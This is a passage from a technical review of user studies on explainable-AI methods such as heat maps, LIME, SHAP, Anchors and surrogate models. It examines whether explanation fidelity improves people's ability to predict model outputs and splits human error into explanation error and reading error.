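While they had the AI's help, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones (p = .021). The later difference of about 9 points was not significant (p = .085). In the 2024 preprint of *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues counted the later result as support for their hypothesis that incorrect explanations impair what people learn, but in the published version they say the data do not support the hypothesis.

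Unlike the experiment with curves, this study compared incorrect explanations with no explanation. People who saw incorrect explanations scored about two points lower than people who saw only the AI's answer, both with help and later without it, but neither difference was significant. Incorrect explanations gave people none of the benefit of correct ones, though they did not clearly make people score lower than having no explanation did.

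## Whether higher fidelity scores go with better human prediction

Baer and colleagues set the fidelity of their explanations by hand. Developers choosing between existing methods can't do that, so they usually compare scores from automatic fidelity tests. If poor fidelity explains the small gains, methods that score higher should also help people more. Researchers mostly didn't find this pattern with images, but it appeared in one study of text. Only some of these researchers asked people to predict the model's output.

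### Six kinds of heat map

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six heat-map methods on 1,150 online participants, who had to predict the model's label whether or not it was correct. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven other new images. Some saw heat maps on the training images, but nobody saw any on the test images, so the maps couldn't reveal the answers. The round's five training examples stayed available during the test, which reduced the need to remember them.

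There were three tasks, each with about 240 participants and two possible labels:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** the photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and the network often confused the two species.

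In the two animal tasks, the network was wrong about half the images shown, so people who simply named the animal would score 50 percent. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness after $K$ training examples as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with heat maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}$$

and combined the values for 5, 10 and 15 examples into one score. The table gives the underlying accuracy in percent, averaged over the three tests. Bold figures are significantly better than training without a map.

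| Heat map in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | **83.4** | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | **74.9** | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

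Grad-CAM colors broad regions of the image. Occlusion covers one square at a time and records how the output changes. The other four methods score individual pixels using the slope of the model's output. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, though Occlusion, like both of them, queries the model on altered inputs.

Colin and colleagues mainly tested fidelity with deletion, which blacks out pixels in order of the scores the explanation method gave them. Methods with better deletion scores did not help people more. In the first two tasks, the least useful methods were among the best on deletion, and they describe the overall relationship as weak and possibly negative. Two other fidelity measures predicted usefulness no better. Poor deletion scores also couldn't explain why no method helped with the foxes.

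These correlations are very uncertain because each task compared only six methods. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant. A measured correlation of −0.3 would be compatible with true values from about −0.89 to 0.68.

The methods also differ in ways unrelated to fidelity. Saliency was the least useful method for huskies and wolves but nearly the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its scattered pixels suit fine details such as leaf veins but make a broad background hard to recognize. They also estimated each map's visual complexity from how well it compressed as an image file. For one task, simpler maps were clearly more useful, so a less faithful map that is easy to read could be more useful than a faithful but cluttered one.

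Colin and colleagues favor the explanation that heat maps failed with foxes because they show where to look but not what matters there. To test this, they used software that approximates human judgments of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. Heat maps were less useful when these regions were more alike, and the fox regions were generally the most alike. The leaf regions highlighted by Integrated Gradients were an exception. Their similarity was 0.411, slightly above every figure for foxes, yet the method significantly improved people's predictions.

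For huskies and leaves, people did better with all six real methods than with the map that marks visually striking regions without using the network. This gives some support to the fidelity view because it suggests that a connection to the model matters, even though deletion scores don't show which of the real methods is most useful.

### Judging whether the model is right

Two other image studies asked people to judge whether the model was correct. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Giang Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people saw a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. The correct response depended on the photograph's true label, so people could do well by recognizing the object without understanding the network.

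The results suggest that many people did this. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 72.4 percent without a heat map, 72.6 percent with Grad-CAM, and 72.1 percent with a map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. On photographs of dog breeds, which most people can't identify, one type of heat map lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 56.7 percent.

Giang Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on images whose heat maps had higher automatic scores. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. But the scores measured how well each map overlapped a box that a person had drawn around the object. This is different from fidelity, because a network may rely on the background. As few as two people saw each combination of image and heat map, so the measure of human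 accuracy was also noisy, which would weaken any real correlation.

Giang Nguyen and colleagues left SHAP out of their main study after a pilot because its heat maps were too noisy to be useful. They made that decision without measuring whether the maps described the network accurately.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) did include LIME. Its 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw one kind of heat map. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three images with maps and estimated what percentage of the images in that class the network labeled correctly. They also predicted which of six new images it would label correctly. Both tasks test knowledge of the network's reliability, but participants never had to say which label it would give.

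| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.127 | 0.734 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.850 | 0.069 | 0.830 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.874 | 0.128 | 0.486 | 21.3 points | 40% |

The first three columns are all fidelity measures. Insertion starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first. Monotonicity checks whether restoring pixels with higher scores raises the network's confidence more. Guided Backpropagation was best on deletion and monotonicity but worst on insertion, where Grad-CAM was best. Grad-CAM was also the most useful method, so Kares and colleagues would have found that the most faithful method was the most useful if they had used only insertion, but not if they had used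 only deletion.

The measures also gave opposite results within the LIME group. People estimated the network's accuracy better for classes where LIME's maps had better deletion scores, but worse for classes where the maps had better insertion scores. Both results were statistically significant, but the analysis accounted only for differences between participants, not between classes. Everyone judged the same 12 classes, so a few unusually easy ones could have produced either result.

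Grad-CAM's advantage may also have come from the display. The original photograph was clearly visible behind its maps, faint behind LIME's and absent behind Guided Backpropagation's. Kares and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the original above each map, but people still had to match the two images by eye.

### Highlighted words

The clearest positive evidence comes from text. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) asked online workers to guess the label a neural network gave a text, even if they thought the network was wrong. The texts were movie reviews, which the network had labeled positive or negative, and messages from newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. Workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted, the ones an explanation method rated as the strongest evidence for the network's label.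 Five workers judged each highlighted text, giving 15,300 answers in total.

In the table, fidelity is the average drop in the network's probability for its predicted label as the top ten words are deleted one by one.

| Highlighted words | Fidelity, reviews | Correct, reviews | Fidelity, messages | Correct, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 | 52.2% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 perturbations | 0.213 | 79.8% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
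| LIME, 5,000 perturbations | 0.243 | 85.1% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 0.244 | 86.8% | 0.142 | 74.4% |
| Slope of the output | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.142 | 79.0% |

Comparing the two versions of LIME is especially useful because they used the same method and display. With ten times as many perturbations, LIME's fidelity rose, and people's accuracy on reviews rose by 5.3 points. That gain is about four standard errors if the answers are independent, but answers from the same worker or about the same review are probably related. The 2.1-point rise on messages could easily be chance. Sampling noise can therefore make LIME less helpful, and more computation can fix some of the problem.

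Dong Nguyen also lowered fidelity deliberately by replacing some of the ten highlighted words in each review with random ones. The original highlights were based on the slope of the network's output. The accuracy figures below combine reviews that the network labeled correctly and incorrectly, and each row covers 810 answers.

| Highlighted words replaced | Fidelity | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
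| 0 of 10 | 0.263 | 85.5% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.204 | 79.9% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.149 | 75.6% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.085 | 73.8% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.041 | 64.6% |

Replacing just two words lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 9 if the answers are independent. Accuracy kept falling as more words were replaced, with no sign of levelling off. Baer and colleagues say all earlier studies of this question used image tasks, which leaves out this experiment.

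But these results don't show that people learned how the network works. People had to guess the label of the same text that was highlighted, so words such as "funniest" and "hilarious" could give away the answer. Random replacements weaken this clue. The experiment therefore shows that fidelity affects how well highlights communicate one prediction, but it can't show whether fidelity also affects what people can predict later without highlights, which Colin and colleagues tested.

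Dong Nguyen also calculated correlations between the fidelity of individual explanations and the share of workers who guessed correctly. For reviews, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 and were highest when the network was wrong and people couldn't rely on their own reading. The calculation seems to include the random highlights, which were bad on both measures, so the correlation among real methods may be weaker. In a regression that controlled for the network's confidence and correctness, a 0.1 increase in fidelity score went with about 5 more points of human accuracy.

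For one group of newsgroup messages that the network had labeled correctly, the correlation was −0.16. Dong Nguyen suspects that the network had learned accidental patterns that confused people. For example, it confidently assigned a message from the atheism group to Christianity because of words such as "thank," "mail" and "question." People guessed "atheism" because they had no reason to connect these words with Christianity. More accurate scores would not have helped them, since the highlights already correctly showed words that influenced the network.

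*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) introduced a method called AIM and reports a study in which 30 students tried to infer the sentiment of 50 movie reviews from ten key words alone. They were right 90.1 percent of the time with AIM's words, 84.1 percent with LIME's and 83.0 percent with those from a third method, L2X. The paper describes these results as consistent with its automatic scores. The students were inferring the true label, but this always matched the model's label because the study used only reviews that the model had labeled correctly.

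Those percentages exclude cases where students couldn't decide, which made up 19.2 percent of LIME's explanations and 12.2 percent of L2X's. If those cases count as failures, LIME drops to about 68 percent, behind L2X at about 73 percent. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) gives less support to automatic scores. Human results for text explanations differed from some of those scores, and LIME did about as well as the baseline or worse.

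### Rules with a known precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, compared LIME with if-then rules whose fidelity is part of their definition. A rule $A$ for an input $x$ has to satisfy

$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\bigr) \ge 0.95$$

where $z$ is a perturbation and $A(z) = 1$ means that the rule applies to it. In other words, at least 95 percent of the perturbations that fit the rule must get the same label as the original input. LIME has no minimum standard of this kind.

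Ribeiro and colleagues had participants predict a model's output for new inputs. Those who saw rules made more precise predictions, with less effort, than those who saw linear explanations or none. This fits the fidelity hypothesis, but rules may also have helped because they include the conditions under which they apply. In one example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad." The weight is accurate for that sentence, but a reader might wrongly apply it to "not good." A rule that requires both "not" and "bad" prevents this mistake. Readers of rules also don't have to add up weights.

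Ribeiro and colleagues also measured success in a way that favored rules, because they counted precision only on inputs where people felt able to predict the model. Suppose a rule covers 40 percent of new cases and is right about 95 percent of them. Someone who answers only those cases has 95 percent precision, but if they had to guess the rest with 50 percent accuracy, their overall accuracy would be 68 percent. Someone who used LIME to answer every case and got 75 percent right would have lower precision but higher overall accuracy. When Hase and Bansal required an answer to every item, Anchor's rules produced no significant gain.

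*Anchors* also cut the number of possible answers from a visual question-answering system from 1,000 to 5 for its human test, according to slides on the paper from a University of Cambridge course. This makes the system easier to predict, but it isn't clear that it helped people shown rules more than people shown LIME explanations.

### What a missing correlation can show

A study can miss a real effect of fidelity if the methods it compares have similar fidelity scores. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), LIME scored 0.622 and SHAP 0.620 on a feature-removal test for a model built from boosted decision trees. No ordinary user study could detect the effect of such a small difference. For the paper's neural network, LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 with three features removed, so a user study with that model would have a much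 better chance of detecting an effect.

Removal tests also depend heavily on the input. In Dong Nguyen's study, the more confident the network was, the more words had to be removed before its label changed. Even with 5,000 LIME perturbations, the rank correlation between confidence and the share of words removed was 0.83. The network was also easier for people to predict when it was more confident. Confidence can therefore hide a link between fidelity and human accuracy, because it worsens the fidelity score while improving human accuracy. Comparing deletion scores between tasks, as Colin and colleagues did with foxes and leaves, is risky for the same reason.

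Given these weaknesses, the lack of correlations doesn't refute the fidelity hypothesis. It doesn't support the hypothesis either, because the results would look much the same if fidelity had no effect. Anyone who dismisses the deletion metric because it failed to predict human accuracy also can't use poor deletion scores as evidence that LIME and SHAP mislead people.

The lack of correlation counts against the stronger claim that deletion scores are a good guide to which method people should use. On huskies and wolves, accuracy varied widely across the six methods, with 17 points between the best and worst, but the scores did not predict this variation.

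Dong Nguyen compared two LIME settings and ran an experiment with replaced words. These are stronger evidence than any correlation between methods because Nguyen kept the display the same.

Similar evidence is missing for tables. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both the fidelity of LIME or SHAP on tables and people's accuracy at predicting the model. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that LIME's scores varied widely and had low fidelity with the settings it tested. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduced a version of LIME whose outputs were significantly closer to the model's on every dataset and classifier tested. Both papers evaluated explanations with automatic measures, while *CoAX* tested people but not the accuracy of the scores. For text, the evidence above dates from 2018 to 2024, and newer studies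 may exist.

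## How much error comes from the explanation and how much from the reader

A person can mispredict a model because the explanation is wrong or because they misread it. To measure how much error comes from each, researchers need to know what the explanation implied about each test item, what the model predicted, and what the person answered. Most of the experiments described so far report only how often the person's answer matched the model's.

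### A study with fidelity fixed in advance

*Rules or Weights?*, by the same team as *CoAX*, controlled the fidelity of its explanations. The team trained one small neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using six features for each. They explained each network with a global surrogate, which imitates the network on all inputs, so the explanation was the same for every item. One group of participants saw a linear surrogate as a table of weights, another saw a decision tree as a flowchart of rules, and a third saw a mix of the two. The team picked test items so that the surrogate's label matched the network's on 90 percent of them.

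The 340 participants had passed a test on reading the display, which another 300 people failed. They knew the labels only as Type 1 and Type 2, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms. In the forward test, they predicted the network's label for 40 items and saw the right answer after each one. They saw the explanation for only some of the items.

On the mushroom data, people in the rules group got 78.7 percent right when they could see the rules and 63.9 percent when they couldn't. On the wine data, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 percent. The weights group got 65.6 percent right on mushrooms with the weights visible, and hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset. People who couldn't see the explanation on one item had already seen it on others, so these differences don't measure simulation gains.

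In the mushroom task, people shown rules were 13.1 points more accurate than people shown weights, although both surrogates matched the network equally often. Items with a wrong explanation made up a tenth of the test, so they can account for at most 10 of those points. The other 3.1 or more must come from items on which both explanations implied the right label.

### Splitting the error

*Rules or Weights?* does not divide people's errors between the explanation and the reader, but a simple calculation gives a rough answer. Let $q$ be fidelity, measured here as the share of test items on which the explanation implies the model's label. Let $r$ be reading accuracy, the share on which the person's answer matches what the explanation implies. With two possible labels, a person can match the model in two ways. They can correctly read an explanation that is right, or they can misread one that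 is wrong, in which case the two mistakes cancel out. If people misread right and wrong explanations equally often, their accuracy is

$$a = rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.9$, this simplifies to $a = 0.1 + 0.8r$. An accuracy of 78.7 percent then implies a reading accuracy of 85.9 percent. If the explanation were always right, the person's accuracy would equal their reading accuracy, so it would rise from 78.7 to 85.9 percent. The table applies the same calculation to all three results with the explanation visible.

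| | Measured accuracy | Implied $r$ | Points added by perfect fidelity | Points added by perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7% | 0.859 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | 0.695 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Wine, rules | 74.8% | 0.810 | 6.2 | 15.2 |

By this estimate, reading the explanations better would help more than improving their fidelity in every case. A four-point error in the measured human accuracy would change the estimated benefit of perfect fidelity by only one point.

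The last two columns don't add up to the whole shortfall. People who saw rules for mushrooms were 21.3 points short of perfect, but the two separate improvements add up to only 18.5. Fixing one kind of mistake also removes the cases in which two mistakes cancelled out, so the second fix improves accuracy more after the first has been made. One fair way to divide the shortfall is to average each fix's gain over the two orders, as a Shapley value does. This assigns about 9 points to the explanation and 13 to the reader for rules, and about 7 and 27 for weights.

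In general, raising fidelity from $q$ to 1 adds

$$(1-q)(2r-1)$$

to a person's accuracy. The benefit is zero for someone whose reading accuracy is 0.5, because they will be right half the time whatever the explanation implies. Someone with a reading accuracy of 0.7 gets 40 percent of the benefit that a perfect reader would.

Under the formula, the gain from perfect fidelity depends on the starting fidelity. For someone who reads explanations as well as the people who saw the mushroom rules, perfect fidelity would add about 7 points if the explanation was already right 90 percent of the time, and about 22 points if it was right only 70 percent of the time. The researchers chose their items to produce the 90 percent figure, so it can't be used as an estimate of the fidelity of LIME or SHAP in other studies.

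### What if the two errors are related?

The calculation assumes that people follow the explanation equally often whether it is right or wrong. To see how much this matters, let $r_1$ be reading accuracy when the explanation is right and $r_0$ when it is wrong. Then

$$a = q\,r_1 + (1-q)(1-r_0)$$

If people read the corrected explanations as well as they read those that were already right, perfect fidelity would raise their accuracy to $r_1$. The table shows how many points this would add on the mushroom data.

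| When the explanation is wrong, people... | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| always follow it | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| follow it as often as when it is right | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| follow it half the time | 3.2 | 1.7 |

There are reasons to expect the true values to lie below the middle row. The tutorial in *Rules or Weights?* warned participants that the explanation might not match the network, and feedback after each item gave them a chance to learn where the explanation went wrong. Some items may also have been hard for both the surrogate and the reader. In an earlier stage of the research, a student adding up the weights struggled to decide on an answer when the total was close to zero, which is also where a linear surrogate is most likely to give the wrong label. If people often guessed on such items, correcting the explanation would help them less than the formula predicts.

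The researchers could have checked this by comparing people's answers with the surrogate's labels. They omitted that comparison as "redundant" because they had set fidelity at 90 percent, but people can reach the same accuracy while following the surrogate to very different degrees. People who saw the mushroom rules would have matched the surrogate on 88.7 percent of items if they always followed it when it was wrong, 85.9 percent if they followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, and 78.7 percent if they followed it half the time when it was wrong.

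However the errors are related, correcting the explanations for a tenth of the items can't add more than 10 percentage points to people's accuracy unless it also changes their answers on the other items. It might, since people who see one explanation fail may stop trusting the others. But a more accurate surrogate might also be more complicated and harder to read, which would reduce the benefit.

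### Reading errors when fidelity is perfect

Another way to measure reading accuracy is to show people the model itself, so that fidelity can't be at fault. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 online participants to work out by hand the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network, and then to say what each model would output after a small change to the input. The features had letters instead of names. The analysis covers the 930 people who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had tried to get every answer right. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on either task.

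| | Original input | Changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% |

People made many mistakes even though they could see everything the model computed. Their accuracies for the tree and the logistic regression are somewhat lower than the reading accuracies of 0.859 and 0.695 implied by the mushroom study, but the tree's accuracy is again higher, by a similar margin. This supports the formula only roughly, because the tasks were different. Slack and colleagues had participants carry out each step of the calculation, including an exponential for the logistic regression. For decision trees, people became less accurate as the number of steps grew.

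When the model outputs a number, researchers can compare the explanation's error with the reader's directly. In the house-price study by Bo and colleagues, people who had to remember a single set of weights missed the explanation's price by about $232,000, while the explanation missed the model's price by about $68,000. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares roughly add, which gives a total error of about $242,000. Perfect fidelity would then reduce the total by only about $10,000. Imperfect fidelity would account for a larger share of the error if people could see the weights on screen.

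### When people edit the input

An explanation that is right about 90 percent of ordinary inputs may be right much less often about edited ones, which would lower $q$.

After the forward test, participants in *Rules or Weights?* had to change the network's label for 40 items by editing one feature of each, without feedback. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. On the mushroom data, the groups did not differ significantly. These figures aren't comparable with the forward results, because people had to choose both the feature and the size of the change, so guessing would not succeed 50 percent of the time.

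A table in the appendix shows how often different strategies changed the network's label and how often they changed the surrogate's in simulated trials with a visible explanation. The simulations used CoXAM, the researchers' computer model of how people reason, which they fitted to each participant's answers, so the figures are not direct measurements of people.

| | Changed the surrogate's label | Changed the network's label |
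|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rough sense of the weights | 71.4% | 44.9% |
| Mushrooms, calculation from the weights | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Mushrooms, crossing a threshold in the rules | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| Wine, rough sense of the weights | 55.8% | 50.3% |
| Wine, calculation from the weights | 57.0% | 47.3% |
| Wine, crossing a threshold in the rules | 61.3% | 33.2% |

A simulated user with a rough sense of the weights picks an influential feature and changes it until the total seems to change sign. On the mushroom data, this strategy failed to change the surrogate's label 28.6 percent of the time, and its success rate was another 26.5 points lower on the network, so the reader and the explanation contributed about equally to the shortfall. On the wine data, the reader accounted for 44.2 points and the explanation for only 5.5.

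The gap on mushrooms implies that the surrogate agreed with the network on fewer than 90 percent of edited inputs. At least 26.5 percent of the edits changed the surrogate's label but not the network's. Even if the two had disagreed on a tenth of the inputs before editing, about 17 percent of the edits must have turned agreement into disagreement.

An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the network's label changes at 0.6, and the surrogate's label changes at 0.5. The two agree on 90 percent of inputs, differing only between 0.5 and 0.6. To change the label of an input at 0.3, a person who trusts the surrogate will raise the feature to just above 0.5, which changes the surrogate's label but not the network's. Someone who starts at 0.8 and lowers the feature to just below 0.5 will change both. If half the inputs a person is given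 start below 0.5 and half start above 0.6, a perfect reader of the surrogate who makes the smallest possible edits will change the network's label only half the time.

Small edits are risky because they stop just past the surrogate's boundary, where the surrogate is most likely to disagree with the network. In the example, raising the feature to 0.62 would have worked. Simulated users also succeeded more often when they went further past the boundary. The researchers conclude that the boundaries of the surrogates and the networks "differ substantially."

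These simulations are less reliable evidence about people than the ones for the forward test. The simulated users' accuracy typically differed from real participants' by 5.5 points on the editing task, compared with 1.8 points on the forward test. Simulated edits can also fail for several reasons, such as choosing a feature that can't be moved far enough, and the success rates don't separate them. A direct measurement would require running both the surrogate and the network on the participants' edits and reporting how often the labels agreed.

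Average error can understate the error on unusual inputs, even when nobody has edited those inputs. In the study by Bo and colleagues, the single set of weights differed from the forest's predicted price by an average of $54,000 for ordinary houses and $107,000 for large ones. LIME's error also rose, from $27,000 to $47,000. People tested mostly on large houses would therefore face much more explanation error than the overall average suggests.

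### An algorithm in place of the reader

Researchers can also estimate how much information a display contains by giving it to an algorithm instead of a person. Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed this method, called SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They convert the information a participant would see into a list of numbers and pair it with the correct answer. They then train a neural network, the "agent," on some of these pairs and test it on new ones. If it does well, the display must contain enough information to answer the question.

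For forward simulation, the agent predicted a model's label on the Adult income data. After 16 training examples, it got 94.2 percent right with LIME explanations, 89.2 percent with Anchor's rules and 82.3 percent with no explanation. After 100 examples, it was always right with LIME. SHAP was nearly as informative, and the agent got 97.3 percent right with it after 32 examples.

Chen and colleagues say these results agree with Hase and Bansal's experiment, where LIME also helped people most on the same data. However, the agent saw an explanation of the input it had to label, unlike people in Hase and Bansal's forward test, and LIME's explanation included the surrogate's prediction. The agent's perfect score is therefore no evidence that studying LIME explanations teaches anyone to predict other inputs. Without the surrogate's prediction and the other totals, the agent's accuracy with LIME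 was 96.3 percent after 1,000 examples. SimEvals also compares the agent with a human accuracy of 81.9 percent, which combines the forward and counterfactual tests.

A second task is more useful for separating the two kinds of error. The agent saw a two-feature input, the model's output and an explanation, and had to say whether raising one feature would raise the output. Each item used a different model, so the agent couldn't learn how one model behaved. Chen and colleagues also gave the task to 80 online workers, 20 for each kind of display. The workers practiced on 15 items with feedback and then took a test on 15 more.

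| | Agent after 16 examples | Agent after 1,000 examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| No explanation | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

With LIME, the agent did almost perfectly after about as much practice as the workers had. The workers' accuracy was 25 points lower, so most of their mistakes can't be due to wrong or missing information in the display. Their scores also varied widely. Chen and colleagues believe many but not all workers learned to use the explanation.

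With SHAP, by contrast, the agent did only slightly better than it did without an explanation, even after 1,000 examples, so a better reader would have gained little. This fits the impossibility theorem, though it is weaker evidence than a proof, because another algorithm might have found a pattern that the agent missed. People who saw SHAP scores did worse than chance. Some may have assumed that a positive score meant that raising the feature would raise the output, as participants tended to do in a pilot with a fuller description of the scores.

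LIME's advantage depends on the task. Both the agent and people did better with SHAP than with LIME at detecting that someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The models in the second task were also smooth functions of only two features, which suits a linear approximation. LIME's score of 99.7 percent therefore doesn't show how faithful it is on ordinary data.

SimEvals can help researchers rule out displays that contain too little information before recruiting anyone, but can't predict how well people will do with the remaining displays. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the agent's accuracy as a measure of an explanation's value to people, and note that small differences between agents may not carry over to people.

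### Simulated readers with human limits

Nofshin and colleagues deliberately limited their simulated users. Each was a decision tree with at most two levels, which rounded numbers to one significant figure and learned from ten examples. Some could add up only the two largest contributions in an explanation. The researchers also built the explanations, designing some to describe the model as accurately as possible near the input. Others had to stay similar for similar inputs or mention only a few features, which could make them less accurate.

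The simulations predicted that accurate explanations would work well for forward simulation, and that short ones would work better for users who could add only two contributions. For questions about a changed input, they predicted that explanations that stayed similar from one input to the next would work better. The model's output in that test followed a steady overall trend with small waves on top. An accurate local explanation described the nearest wave, which was a poor guide to the output after a larger change.

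Nofshin and colleagues tested the simulations' predictions on 156 people, who answered questions about the health of imaginary aliens. Of the 17 predicted differences between types of explanation, seven held when all participants were analyzed together, and 13 held among the half who scored highest. Each type of explanation had only about ten readers per task, so comparisons within the top half involve about five people per type. Selecting people by their scores also removes much of the variation that could hide a difference.

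The pattern still matches what the formula would predict if only some people could use the explanations. In one forward test, some people got nearly everything right while others scored close to chance.
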